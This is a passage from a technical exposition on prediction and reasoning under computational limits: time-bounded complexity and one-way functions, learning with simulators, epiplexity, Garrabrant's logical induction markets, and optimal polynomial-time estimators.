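Anyone who could calculate $Q^t(x)$ could also tell the generator's outputs from real coin tosses. In the example with the seed, $Q^t$ gives each output a probability of about $2^{-328}$ or more. Since the probabilities sum to 1, at most $2^{328}$ of the $2^{1000000}$ strings of that length can have a probability this high. Almost every sequence of real coin tosses therefore has a far lower probability.

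Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that the converse also holds. For any polynomial limit $t(n)\ge(1+\varepsilon)n$ with $\varepsilon>0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is mildly hard on average. Mildly hard means that, for some polynomial $p$, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm computes $K^t$ correctly on more than a fraction $1-1/p(n)$ of the $n$-bit strings. This condition is weak, since with $p(n)=n^2$ it would allow an algorithm to be right on all but one in a million 1,000-bit strings.

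The one-way function built from the hardness of $K^t$ takes a length $\ell$ and a program of $\ell$ bits, and outputs $\ell$ together with whatever the program prints within $t$ steps. Anyone who can invert this function can find $K^t(x)$ by trying to invert it on $(\ell, x)$ for $\ell = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ until a program is found. The converse, that one-way functions make $K^t$ hard, is harder to prove. The outputs of an ordinary pseudorandom generator are a tiny fraction of all strings, so an algorithm could compute $K^t$ correctly on most strings and still be wrong on every output of the generator. Liu and Pass therefore use a generator whose outputs are common enough to rule this out.

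Under a time limit, the order of the data also matters. If the 128-bit seed comes first and the generator's output second, a predictor that knows the generator loses 128 bits on the seed and nothing afterwards. If the output comes first, a feasible predictor loses about a million bits before it reaches the seed. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) credits Longpré and Mocas with proving that $K^t$, like Levin complexity, lacks the symmetry of information that $K$ has, provided one-way functions exist.

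The 2024 paper compares predictability with compressibility for infinite sequences. The dimension of a sequence is roughly the lowest loss per symbol that predictors of a given kind can achieve on it. With no time limit, this equals the number of bits per symbol in the sequence's shortest descriptions. The paper proves that the polynomial-time versions of these two quantities differ if one-way functions exist. In that case, a sequence can have short descriptions that can be decoded quickly and still be unpredictable to every fast predictor. This result answers a question that had been open since 2004.

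### If one-way functions do not exist

Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima have studied how much of Solomonoff's theory would become feasible in a world without one-way functions. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, which Nanashima co-wrote, describes their results. They build on a method from Impagliazzo and Levin's work for continuing a string $x$ according to $Q^t$. Its running time contains the factor $2^{d}$, where

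$$d=-\log_2Q^t(x)-K(x)$$

is the computational depth of $x$, roughly the number of bits that a slow program could save over the fast ones. In the earlier example of a slow 20-bit program and a fast 30-bit program for the same data, a time limit between their running times gives a depth of about 10 bits and a factor of about 1,000. The generator's output has almost no depth, because a fast program already describes it about as briefly as possible. In a world without one-way functions, this method would therefore predict it efficiently.

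Hirahara and Nanashima proved in 2023 that in such a world, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any efficiently samplable distribution whose sampling program has at most logarithmic depth. Given independent samples, the algorithm constructs a new sampler that imitates the original. The theorem covers, for instance, a sampling program that an efficient random procedure picked in secret.

In general, the history that an $s$-bit program generates can have a depth proportional to $s$, which makes the method exponentially slow. Hirahara and Nanashima removed this obstacle in 2026 under the stronger assumption that a fast randomised algorithm can estimate the complexity of any string $x$ of length $n$ by a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)+O(\log n)$.

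Their predictor divides the history into long blocks. It gives the completed blocks to the candidate programs as extra input and conditions only on the part of the current block already seen. The depths of the blocks, each measured given the blocks before it, add up to at most about $s$ plus a logarithmic term per block. A typical block therefore has only logarithmic depth, and the exponential factor becomes polynomial.

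The predictor needs far more data than Solomonoff's. Suppose the data come one bit at a time from a 328-bit program, and the predicted probabilities must be within 0.1 of the true ones at 90 percent of positions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem requires about $3\times10^{13}$ bits of data, while a predictor with unlimited computation needs about 330,000. Whether the feasible predictor can match the smaller number is an open problem.

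The stronger assumption rules out one-way functions, so most cryptographers would expect it to be false. But nobody knows which of the five possible worlds Impagliazzo described in 1995 is ours. In Heuristica, some problems with quickly checkable solutions are hard, but fast algorithms solve them on nearly all the inputs that come up. In Pessiland, such problems are hard on typical inputs too, yet one-way functions still do not exist. Efficient universal prediction is possible in Heuristica. In worlds with secure cryptography, no efficient algorithm can achieve even the much weaker goal of predicting the outputs of arbitrary small circuits slightly better than chance on average. The success of machine learning is compatible with this, because practical learning algorithms have no guarantees for arbitrary circuits.

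### Learning labels instead of predicting the data

Many learning problems do not require predicting the data. A spam filter, for example, does not have to predict the next message. Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) showed in *Learning with Simulators* that being able to sample from a universal distribution is enough for such problems.

In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a data point, guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and then sees the correct label. An unknown process generates the points, and each may depend on all earlier ones. The only condition is that some program can generate the first $t$ points within $p(t)$ steps, for a polynomial $p$ fixed in advance. The labels follow a single rule from a known class, and this rule must not depend on which points the process produces.

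How hard the class is to learn depends on its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules, which give 1 to every number above some cutoff and 0 to the rest, have VC dimension 1, since none of them gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. Rules that give 1 to everything inside an interval and 0 to the rest have VC dimension 2. When the points are independent, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Even thresholds are not learnable if an adversary chooses the points, because the adversary can keep choosing the middle of the range where the cutoff might still lie.

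Voitovych and colleagues first construct a universal sampler $\mu$. It picks a program length $n$ with probability proportional to $1/n^2$, fills in the program and its random input with coin tosses, and runs it for $p(T)$ steps. Half the time it instead outputs a random string in the right format. If $K$ is the length of the shortest program that samples the true process $P$ within the time limit, the sampler picks that program with probability of about $1/(K^2\,2^{K})$. Hence, for every sequence $x$ of points,

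$$\log_2\frac{P(x)}{\mu(x)}\;\le\;K+2\log_2K+O(1).$$

Before the first round, the learner uses this sampler to draw $T$ simulated points and lists every way a rule in the class could label them. For VC dimension $d$, the number of labellings grows at most like $T^d$. For example, threshold rules can label 1,000 points in at most 1,001 ways. The learner then trains a classifier on each labelling. In each round, it picks a classifier at random to make its guess. After seeing the label, it lowers the weight of every classifier that was wrong. The method needs a subroutine that finds a rule in the class consistent with given labels.

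One of the classifiers was trained on the labels that the true rule would give, and its error rate on simulated points is about $d/T$. But the simulation may have run the true process as rarely as once in $K^2\,2^K$ attempts, so the classifier's error rate on the real points could be $K^2\,2^K$ times higher. This gives the exponential term in the regret, which is measured here in mistakes. A slower algorithm reduces the dependence on $K$ from exponential to linear by drawing a number of samples exponential in $T$. The table omits constant factors.

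| | Faster algorithm | Slower algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | polynomial in $T^d$ and $p(T)$ | exponential in $T$ |
| Bound on regret | $d\log_2T+d\,K^2\,2^K$ | $d\log_2T+d\,K$ |
| Thresholds, $T=10^6$, $K=10$ | about 100,000 | 30 |
| Thresholds, $T=10^6$, $K=100$ | about $10^{34}$ | 120 |

A predictor can make at most a million mistakes in a million rounds, so over that many rounds the faster algorithm's bound is vacuous for a process of 100 bits. The bound still implies that for any fixed process, the fraction of mistakes goes to zero as $T$ grows. Voitovych and colleagues compare their algorithm to Levin search, whose running time is multiplied by a factor that depends on the program's length. In their faster algorithm, a similar factor multiplies the number of mistakes instead.

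The theorem applies even to pseudorandom data. If we cut the million-bit string into 20-bit numbers and label each number by a threshold rule, the learner can eventually label new numbers correctly without being able to predict the numbers themselves. The theorem does not cover predicting the next number's first bit, because each label would then depend on a later point, which the condition on the labels rules out.

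This condition is essential. Let the first point be 0.5, and let each later point be the middle of the left or right half of the remaining range, chosen with equal probability, so that the second point is 0.25 or 0.75. Label each point by whether the next one lies to its right. Some threshold rule always fits these labels, but each label is an independent fair coin toss, so even a learner given a full description of the process is wrong half the time on average.

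A simulator that can continue a given history would remove most of these limitations. With such a simulator, Voitovych and colleagues obtain regret of order $\sqrt{dT(1+D)}$ in polynomial time, where $D is$ the amount by which the simulator's average log loss exceeds that of the true process. The result also holds when no rule in the class fits the labels exactly. For the universal sampler, however, continuing a given history efficiently would break one-way functions.

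Narrower families of processes avoid this problem. In a linear dynamical system, each state is a fixed matrix times the previous state, plus random noise. A simulator can start with a Gaussian distribution over the unknown matrix and update it on the observed states with a simple formula. It can then draw a matrix from the updated distribution and use it to continue the history. The learner doesn't need to identify the true matrix, a task that can be much harder than simulation.

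### Structure that a bounded observer can find

For $M$, the million pseudorandom bits are simple, and for any feasible predictor they are noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the observer's limits into account. Consider all programs $P$ that assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a given time limit, and choose the one that minimises

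$$\ell(P)+\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2P(X)\bigr].$$

The first term is the program's length and the second is its expected log loss. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure the observer can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to the observer. The next table applies the definition to three sources of a million bits, with and without a time limit.

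| Source | Structure, no limit | Randomness, no limit | Structure, polynomial time | Randomness, polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ones | a short loop | 0 | a short loop | 0 |
| Coin tosses | a short program | 1,000,000 | a short program | 1,000,000 |
| Generator with a random 128-bit seed | about 200 bits | 128 | a short program | about 1,000,000 |

A bounded observer cannot distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses. The best feasible model gives every bit even odds, so the output has almost maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

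Simply adding a time limit to older measures of structure does not work. One such measure, sophistication, splits the shortest description of a string into a program and an input for it, and counts only the program as structure. The program must halt on every input, because otherwise the universal machine could always serve as the program and the entire description would count as input. With a time limit, this requirement no longer rules out the universal machine, since a version that stops after $t$ steps always halts and has a short program. Every string would then have the same small amount of structure.

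Epiplexity avoids this collapse because its models must calculate probabilities. $Q^t$ is the counterpart of the clocked machine, and if one-way functions exist, no fast program can calculate the probabilities of $Q^t$.

Epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generated the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules update a grid of cells, and an observer with unlimited time could run those rules. A bounded observer does better by learning how the shapes they produce move and collide, which takes a model longer than the rules. Finzi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from their rules alone. By classical measures, its large network contains hardly any information beyond those rules and the training method, although it plays better than any human.

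One way to estimate epiplexity in practice is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per symbol over a million symbols, the area is a million bits. On pseudorandom data the curve stays flat and the area is close to zero. A more rigorous method adds up the differences between the predictions of a teacher network and those of a student network that learns from it.

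In the paper's experiments, simulating simple deterministic systems such as cellular automata (grids of cells like the Game of Life) created both apparent randomness and learnable structure. Presenting the same data in a different order sometimes raised the estimated epiplexity and improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, even though the training loss was worse. Epiplexity also helped explain why training on text transfers to more tasks than training on images, and why some ways of selecting training data work well.

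Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, since the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it. The estimates depend on the network and how it was trained, whereas the definition refers to the best program within the time limit. If a network's loss curve is flat, the data may still contain structure that another fast program would find.

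## Logical induction: probabilities for unproved statements

Savage's gambler needs a probability for a digit of π that nobody has computed, and an agent with coherent beliefs cannot supply one. Under logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, beliefs may be incoherent at any given moment, as long as no fast program can make unlimited money by betting against them. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about what a given program will print, whereas speed priors and their relatives assign them to strings of data.

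### A market in sentences

On each day $n$, the reasoner gives each sentence $\varphi$ a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, which is also its probability for $\varphi$. Traders can buy or sell shares of $\varphi$ at this price, and a share is worth 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 otherwise. A market is the sequence of these daily price lists, and a program must be able to compute it.

Meanwhile another program, the deductive process, releases a growing list of theorems. By day $n$ it might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes all the theorems released so far true. Until a proof about the digit of π appears, the digit is wrong in some plausible worlds.

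A trader is a program that, in time polynomial in $n$, writes down a strategy for day $n$. The strategy is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into numbers of shares to buy or sell. Write $T_i[\varphi]$ for the number of shares of $\varphi$ that the trader buys on day $i$, with a minus sign for sales. After $n$ days, its net worth in world $W$ is

$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\varphi}T_i[\varphi]\,\bigl(W(\varphi)-P_i(\varphi)\bigr),$$

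where $W(\varphi)$ is 1 if $\varphi$ is true in $W$ and 0 if it is false. Now collect these values for every day $n$ and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the collection has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. In other words, no such trader can have bounded possible losses and unbounded possible profits.

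*Possible* profits count because the axioms leave some sentences undecided. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid only for proved sentences would give the probability that a sentence is provable. If the axioms prove neither a sentence nor its negation, shares in both would be worthless in that market. But exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so one share of each is worth 1 in total. Or suppose the axioms prove "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither $\varphi$ nor $\psi$ alone. A trader that buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 0.2 and ten of $\psi$ at 0.3 spends 5. Once the deductive process releases "$\varphi$ or $\psi$", the shares are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

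Strategies must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price cannot make the size of an order jump. Without this rule, there might be no safe prices. Let $\chi$ be the statement that today's price of $\chi$ is below 0.5. A trader that buys $\chi$ below 0.5 and sells it otherwise makes money at any price. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must not trade at some price in between.

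### Exploiting a market that prices theorems at one half

Suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms cannot prove this for all inputs at once. Let $\varphi_n$ be the statement that the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. Running the program proves each $\varphi_n$ separately, and the deductive process releases $\varphi_n$ on day $2^n$. Suppose also that the market does not adjust to the pattern and prices $\varphi_n$ at 0.5 on day $n$.

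A trader can buy one share of $\varphi_1$ on day 1, wait for its proof on day 2, buy one share of $\varphi_2$ that day, wait for the proof on day 4, and so on.

| Day | Purchase | Total spent | Shares proved | Lowest plausible worth | Highest plausible worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\varphi_1$ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | $\varphi_2$ | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | $\varphi_4$ | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
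| 16 | $\varphi_{16}$ | 2.0 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 65,536 | $\varphi_{65536}$ | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The trader never risks more than 0.5, and its worth grows without limit, so it exploits the market. It makes its next purchase only on day $2^{65536}$, but under the criterion the growth can be arbitrarily slow.

The trader must wait for each proof before buying again. If it bought a share every day, it would have spent 500 by day 1,000, with only nine shares proved. It could still lose 491, and this possible loss would keep growing, so the trader would not count as exploiting the market.

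### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor by giving an algorithm that calculates the prices. The algorithm uses a list of all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each day it runs each active pair's program for at most the number of steps that the polynomial allows, and treats an unfinished or invalid answer as no trade. The list includes every polynomial-time trader. The $k$th trader starts on day $k$, so only finitely many are active on any day.

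Next, for each trader and each whole number $b$, the algorithm builds a version of the trader that cannot lose more than $b$ in any plausible world. Suppose the budget $b$ is 1, and in one plausible world the trader has already lost 0.6 and could lose another 0.8 on today's order. Only 0.4 remains, so this version places half the order. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so a version with a large enough budget never has to reduce an order and also exploits the market.

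The algorithm then adds all these versions into one combined trader, giving the $k$th trader with budget $b$ the weight $2^{-k-b}$. The most the combined trader can lose is

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\sum_{b\ge1}2^{-k-b}\,b=2.$$

If any version exploits the market, the combined trader receives a fixed fraction of its unlimited profits and loses at most 2 on the others, so it exploits the market too. The algorithm can therefore stop every trader on the list from exploiting the market by stopping the combined trader.

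It does so by setting prices after reading the combined trader's strategy for the day. The strategy involves finitely many sentences. For any list $v$ of prices for them, let $T(v)[\varphi]$ be the number of shares of $\varphi$ the combined trader would buy at those prices. Now adjust each price by the rule

$$v(\varphi)\;\longmapsto\;\max\bigl(0,\;\min(1,\;v(\varphi)+T(v)[\varphi])\bigr).$$

This raises the price of whatever the trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. The rule is continuous and always gives prices between 0 and 1, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys sentences only at 1 and sells them only at 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

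For example, suppose one trader with weight 1/2 orders $0.9-p$ shares of a sentence at price $p$, and another with weight 1/4 orders $0.3-p$. A negative order is a sale. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.1 shares after weighting and the second sells 0.1. The orders cancel, and the price is the average of 0.9 and 0.3 with 0.9 counted twice.

The algorithm finds its prices by brute force, trying lists of fractions until it finds one at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ on day $n$ in any world. To check a list, it only has to consider truth values for the sentences in the trader's strategy for that day. The combined trader's gains over all days add up to at most 1, so neither it nor any polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

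*Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) proves a related result about ordinary trading. For every computable trader, there is a computable sequence of prices that moves against each position the trader takes. The sequence depends on the trader, and the proof gives no single sequence that defeats every trader. Logical induction needs only one market because an algorithm can list the polynomial-time traders and combine them. No algorithm can list exactly the computable traders, since it would have to determine which programs always finish.

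### Convergence and coherence in the limit

Most proofs about logical inductors show that a trader could exploit any market that lacked the desired property. Convergence is the simplest case. If the price of a sentence fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 0.2 each time. The price of every sentence must therefore approach a limit, written $P_\infty(\varphi)$.

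These limiting prices are coherent. Suppose the axioms prove that $\varphi$ and $\psi$ cannot both be true, and the prices settle at 0.3 for $\varphi$, 0.4 for $\psi$ and 0.6 for "$\varphi$ or $\psi$". Once the proof appears, a trader can buy "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" and sell the other two each day. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, leaving a profit of 0.1 per day. Similar trades force the price of every theorem to 1 and of every refutable sentence to 0.

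No program can compute coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic, so the limiting prices are uncomputable, and the daily prices, which are computable, are always somewhat incoherent. Demski had already published an algorithm in 2012 whose limiting probabilities are coherent. "Logical Induction" went further by showing that its algorithm's probabilities become reasonable long before the statements are proved.

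### Learning patterns ahead of proof

Suppose a polynomial-time program can write down a sequence of theorems $\varphi_1,\varphi_2,\ldots$, even if their proofs are extremely long. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $P_n(\varphi_n)$ then approaches 1. If the price were below 0.9 on infinitely many days, a trader like the one that bought shares at one half could buy on some of those days, wait for the proofs and gain at least 0.1 per share. To keep its strategy continuous, the trader could buy a full share when the price is below 0.8, none when it is above 0.9 and part of a share in between.

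The theorem holds however quickly the proofs grow in length. For example, suppose Peano arithmetic is consistent, and let $f$ be any computable function. As $n$ grows, a logical inductor assigns a probability approaching 1 to the statement that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction with a proof of at most $f(n)$ symbols. Each such statement can be proved by checking every proof up to that length. The full statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent cannot be proved from the same axioms, and its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Similarly, if a program never halts but the axioms cannot prove it, the probability that it runs for more than $f(n)$ steps approaches 1, but the limiting probability that it runs forever is less than 1.

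Prices also come to satisfy relations between statements whose truth is still unknown. For the program that prints 0, 1 or 2, exactly one of three statements about its output on input $n$ is true. If their prices on day $n$ add up to 1.1, a trader can sell one share of each, pay out 1 later and keep 0.1. The sum must therefore approach 1, even if nobody can tell which statement is true. The general theorem covers every linear inequality between truth values that a polynomial-time program can generate, including those which say that exactly three of seven statements are true.

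### Frequencies for digits nobody can predict

For the gambler, let $\varphi_n$ be the statement that the $10^n$th decimal digit of π is a 7. The statement is short, but computing the digit by known methods takes time exponential in $n$. Some of these statements are true and some are false, so the theorem about sequences of provable statements does not apply.

Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence pseudorandom with frequency 0.1 if a tenth of the statements are true in the long run, both overall and in every infinite selection a trader could make. The selection may give statements fractional weights and use the market's prices. Under this condition, $P_n(\varphi_n)$ approaches 0.1. If the price were 0.07 infinitely often, a trader could buy a thousand shares on those days for about 70. About 100 of them would eventually pay 1 each, for a gain of about 30. The trader bounds its risk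 by limiting how many unsettled shares it holds. The digits of π appear to satisfy the condition, but nobody has proved that they do.

Each price still goes to 0 or 1 eventually, once the deductive process settles the digit. Until then, the market can give the probability the gambler wanted.

Checking whether such probabilities are well calibrated can be difficult. Suppose statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and one unpredictable digit determines the truth of a whole block. A reasoner is right to give each statement probability one half, but a block of a billion true statements will make it look badly biased. The calibration theorem is therefore conditional. If the fraction of true statements among those assigned probabilities near 80 percent converges, its limit is near 80 percent.

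### Unprovable statements and the universal distribution

If the axioms do not refute a sentence, its limiting probability is above zero. If the price of such a sentence fell towards 0, a trader could buy one share below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8 and so on, spending at most 1 in total. The sentence is always true in some plausible world, so the trader's possible profit would grow without limit. This counts as exploitation by definition, even if the trader never receives the profit.

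A stronger version of this argument connects logical induction with Solomonoff's theory. Add symbols $b_1,b_2,\ldots$ to the language, each true or false, with no axioms about them. They can represent the bits of a data sequence. Write $P_\infty(x)$ for the limiting probability that the first bits spell out the string $x$. Then, for some positive constant $C$,

$$P_\infty(x)\;\ge\;C\,M(x)\quad\text{for every }x.$$

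To see roughly why, suppose there were no such constant. Then for each $k$, a trader could compute better and better lower bounds on $M$ until it found a string $x$ with a price below $4^{-k}M(x)$. It would buy $2^k$ shares of the statement that the bits begin with $x$, for at most $2^{-k}M(x)$. Since $M$ gives strings a total probability of at most 1 when none is a prefix of another, purchases on such strings cost at most $2^{-k}$ for each $k$, and at most 1 for all $k$ together. But in the world where the bits begin with the chosen $x$, the trader gains nearly $2^k$.

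The limiting probabilities $P_\infty$ therefore satisfy Solomonoff's regret bound up to a constant. However, $M$ does not dominate $P_\infty$, because $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to the set of all consistent completions of the axioms of arithmetic, while $M$ gives that set probability zero.

This dominance holds only for the limiting prices, not for the prices on any particular day. A reasoner that has to predict the next bit by day $n$ has only $P_n$. The theorem is therefore consistent with Putnam's argument that every computable predictor fails badly on some computable sequence.

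### Beliefs about future beliefs

Sentences in the market can refer to the market's own prices. Let $\chi_n$ be the statement that $P_n(\chi_n)$ is below 0.8. If the market reliably set this price well below 0.8, traders would profit by buying, and if it set it well above, they would profit by selling. The price therefore approaches 0.8, so closely that a polynomial-time trader cannot tell which side it will fall on. Reflective oracles avoid a similar paradox by answering at random, but logical induction doesn't need randomness because the traders' strategies are continuous.

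By the same kind of argument, today's probabilities agree with the market's expectation of its later ones. Suppose a share of $\varphi$ costs 0.4 today, while a contract that pays whatever the share costs on a certain later day sells for 0.6. One can build such a contract, to any desired precision, from sentences about the later price. A trader buys the share and sells the contract, which leaves it 0.2 ahead. On the later day it sells the share for what it owes on the contract. The trader would exploit a market that offered this opportunity infinitely often.

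Garrabrant and colleagues extend the result to a form of self-trust. Let $I_n$ be a quantity that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the later price of $\varphi_n$ passes some level $p$, and write $\mathbb{E}_n$ for expected values according to the prices on day $n$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[\varphi_n\cdot I_n\bigr]\;\ge\;p\,\mathbb{E}_n\bigl[I_n\bigr]-\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varphi_n$ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the error $\varepsilon_n$ goes to zero. Roughly, given that it will later consider a statement at least 95 percent likely, the inductor already considers it at least 95 percent likely. If this failed, a trader could make the trade above with contracts that pay only when the later price exceeds $p$. The smooth rise matters, because a sharp cutoff would give the wrong answer for a statement such as "the later price of this statement will be below 0.5". Given that the later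 price is exactly 0.5 or more, that statement is certainly false.

### How far this answers logical omniscience

A logical inductor can be uncertain about the consequences of its axioms and still learn patterns in them, which neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI can do. The criterion is also much stricter than Hacking's proposal, because traders can exploit an agent that keeps missing connections a fast program could find.

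But the criterion does not constrain any single probability at any single time. If we set every price to zero on day 23, the market is still a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a finite amount from the mistake. The theorem about digits implies that $P_n(\varphi_n)$ eventually gets close to 0.1, but it does not guarantee that this happens by day 100, when the digit is the $10^{100}$th. MacFie reached a similar conclusion by a different argument, that a standard for such probabilities can apply only to a whole class of questions.

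Logical inductors also lack some features of idealised reasoning. If a generalisation such as "every number has this property" is true but the axioms do not prove it, its limiting probability stays below 1. One might want the probability to approach 1 as the reasoner checks more numbers, but no method can achieve this while also being computably approximable and coherent in the limit. Logical inductors are also not guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a theorem were false. Before mathematicians proved Fermat's last theorem, they could say a good deal about what its falsity would imply. An inductor may have reasonable conditional probabilities of this kind before a theorem is proved, but no known result guarantees it.

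Garrabrant and colleagues claim only a weak solution to Garber's problem of old evidence. Their algorithm finds new patterns in old data as more traders become active, but it does so by going through every polynomial-time program. A shorter paper on the same work, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), adds that the way the algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and that a more principled account of single updates may exist.

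Logical induction also leaves the gambler's decision unsolved. The algorithm cannot direct its computation to the digit that matters for a bet, and it does not weigh the value of further computation against the resources required. A decision-maker could use a logical inductor's probabilities to estimate the likely result of an unfinished computation, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe this use as speculative.

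### Running time and the lack of deadlines

The 2016 paper gives no formula for the algorithm's running time, which Garrabrant and colleagues call underspecified because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. In the search for prices alone, twenty sentences with prices in steps of a thousandth give about $10^{60}$ possible price lists, and checking each one can involve about a million combinations of truth values. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time abysmal, but say they chose their definitions for clarity. They argue that the right comparison is with Solomonoff's predictor, which is not computable but has inspired practical methods for combining predictions.

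Even with a faster implementation, no program could calculate, for every theorem and every level below 1, a deadline after which the theorem's price stays above that level. Suppose a program could. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also searching for a day after a calculated deadline on which the price is below the corresponding level. If the sentence is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search would succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this limit applies to every logical inductor. They leave open how running time trades off against speed of convergence, a question that could still have useful answers for narrower classes of sentences.

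The market outdoes polynomial-time traders only because it spends far more time than they do, and a version of Putnam's argument shows that this is unavoidable. Suppose a polynomial-time program could compute the prices, and let $\chi_n$ be the statement that $P_n(\chi_n)$ is below 0.5. A trader could run that program itself, then buy one share of $\chi_n$ if the price is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 0.5 on each bet, and it could wait for each bet to settle before making another. The continuity rule would not stop it, because it would submit a fixed order after computing the price itself. So no logical inductor for arithmetic can run in polynomial time.

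Garrabrant and colleagues reply that their framework does not depend on polynomial time. For example, the same construction with traders limited to linear time would give a less capable but faster inductor. The market would then take less time to run, but still more than its traders. The predictor that runs a growing list of programs also needs extra time, but only by a modest factor, whereas the known algorithm for logical induction relies on exhaustive search.

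The extra time only partly explains what the market achieves. For a given deductive process, some computable function limits how long the algorithm runs on day $n$. Even if the proofs in a sequence of theorems grow faster than that function, the prices on day $n$ still approach 1. The market therefore learns to assign probabilities close to 1 to theorems whose proofs it could not have found in the time available, but how long this learning takes is unknown.

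### Applications to programs and language models

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests applying logical induction to games between programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. But a FairBot with a limit on proof length treats an opponent whose cooperation it nearly proved the same as one that will certainly defect. Levine suggests that a logical inductor could give the program a probability that the opponent will cooperate, and refine it while the search for a proof continues. However, logical induction doesn't guarantee a good probability by any given time, and a player in a single game needs one before it moves.

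In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an experiment with a limited subject area, a small collection of fast traders, and standard approximation methods in place of the exhaustive search. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related betting test to language models. It takes a finite set of statements with known logical relations and treats the model's probability of answering yes to each statement as its price. It measures incoherence as the largest profit that a portfolio of limited size can guarantee in every consistent world. Restricting the class of traders gives easier versions of the test.

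The test also requires a model to give a statement the same price however the question is worded. If the model gives 0.7 under one wording and 0.6 under another, a trader can sell half a share at the higher price and buy half at the lower, for a certain gain of 0.05. Because the set of statements is finite and the relations are known in advance, this profit can be measured at a fixed time, unlike the unlimited profits in the logical induction criterion. But a model can pass the test and still be wrong about every statement whose truth the known relations don't determine.

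## Other standards for the beliefs of bounded reasoners

Logical induction judges a set of prices by whether fast traders can exploit it. Other standards also use fast opponents but give them a different task, such as making smaller errors, promising higher rewards or telling predictions from real outcomes. Infra-Bayesianism, the last of the four approaches below, replaces a single probability distribution with a set of distributions.

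### Estimates that no fast program can improve

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet. A friend points to the licence plate 7614829 and offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About one number in 16 of this size is prime. Anyone can check that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, which raises the chance that it is prime to about 24 percent. The bet is favourable if that chance is above 1 in 11, so it makes sense to accept, although the number is in fact composite ($271\times28{,}099$).

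To make such estimates precise, let $f(x)$ be 1 if the answer to question $x$ is yes and 0 if it is no, and let the questions of each size $k$ come from a fixed distribution. A polynomial-time program $P$ is an optimal estimator if every polynomial-time program $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(P(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\bigr]+\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ may depend on $Q$ but shrinks faster than any fixed power of $1/k$. Squared error rewards honest probabilities. If 24 percent of such numbers are prime, an estimate of 0.24 has an expected error of 0.18, while an estimate of 0 has an error of 0.24.

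The errors of an optimal estimator contain no pattern that a fast program can detect. Let $S$ be a polynomial-time program that reads the question and the estimate and outputs a number between −1 and 1. Suppose its output is correlated with the error, so that $\mathbb{E}[(P-f)S]=c$. Then $P-cS$ is also a fast program, and its expected squared error is lower than that of $P$ by

$$2c^2-c^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]\;\ge\;c^2.$$

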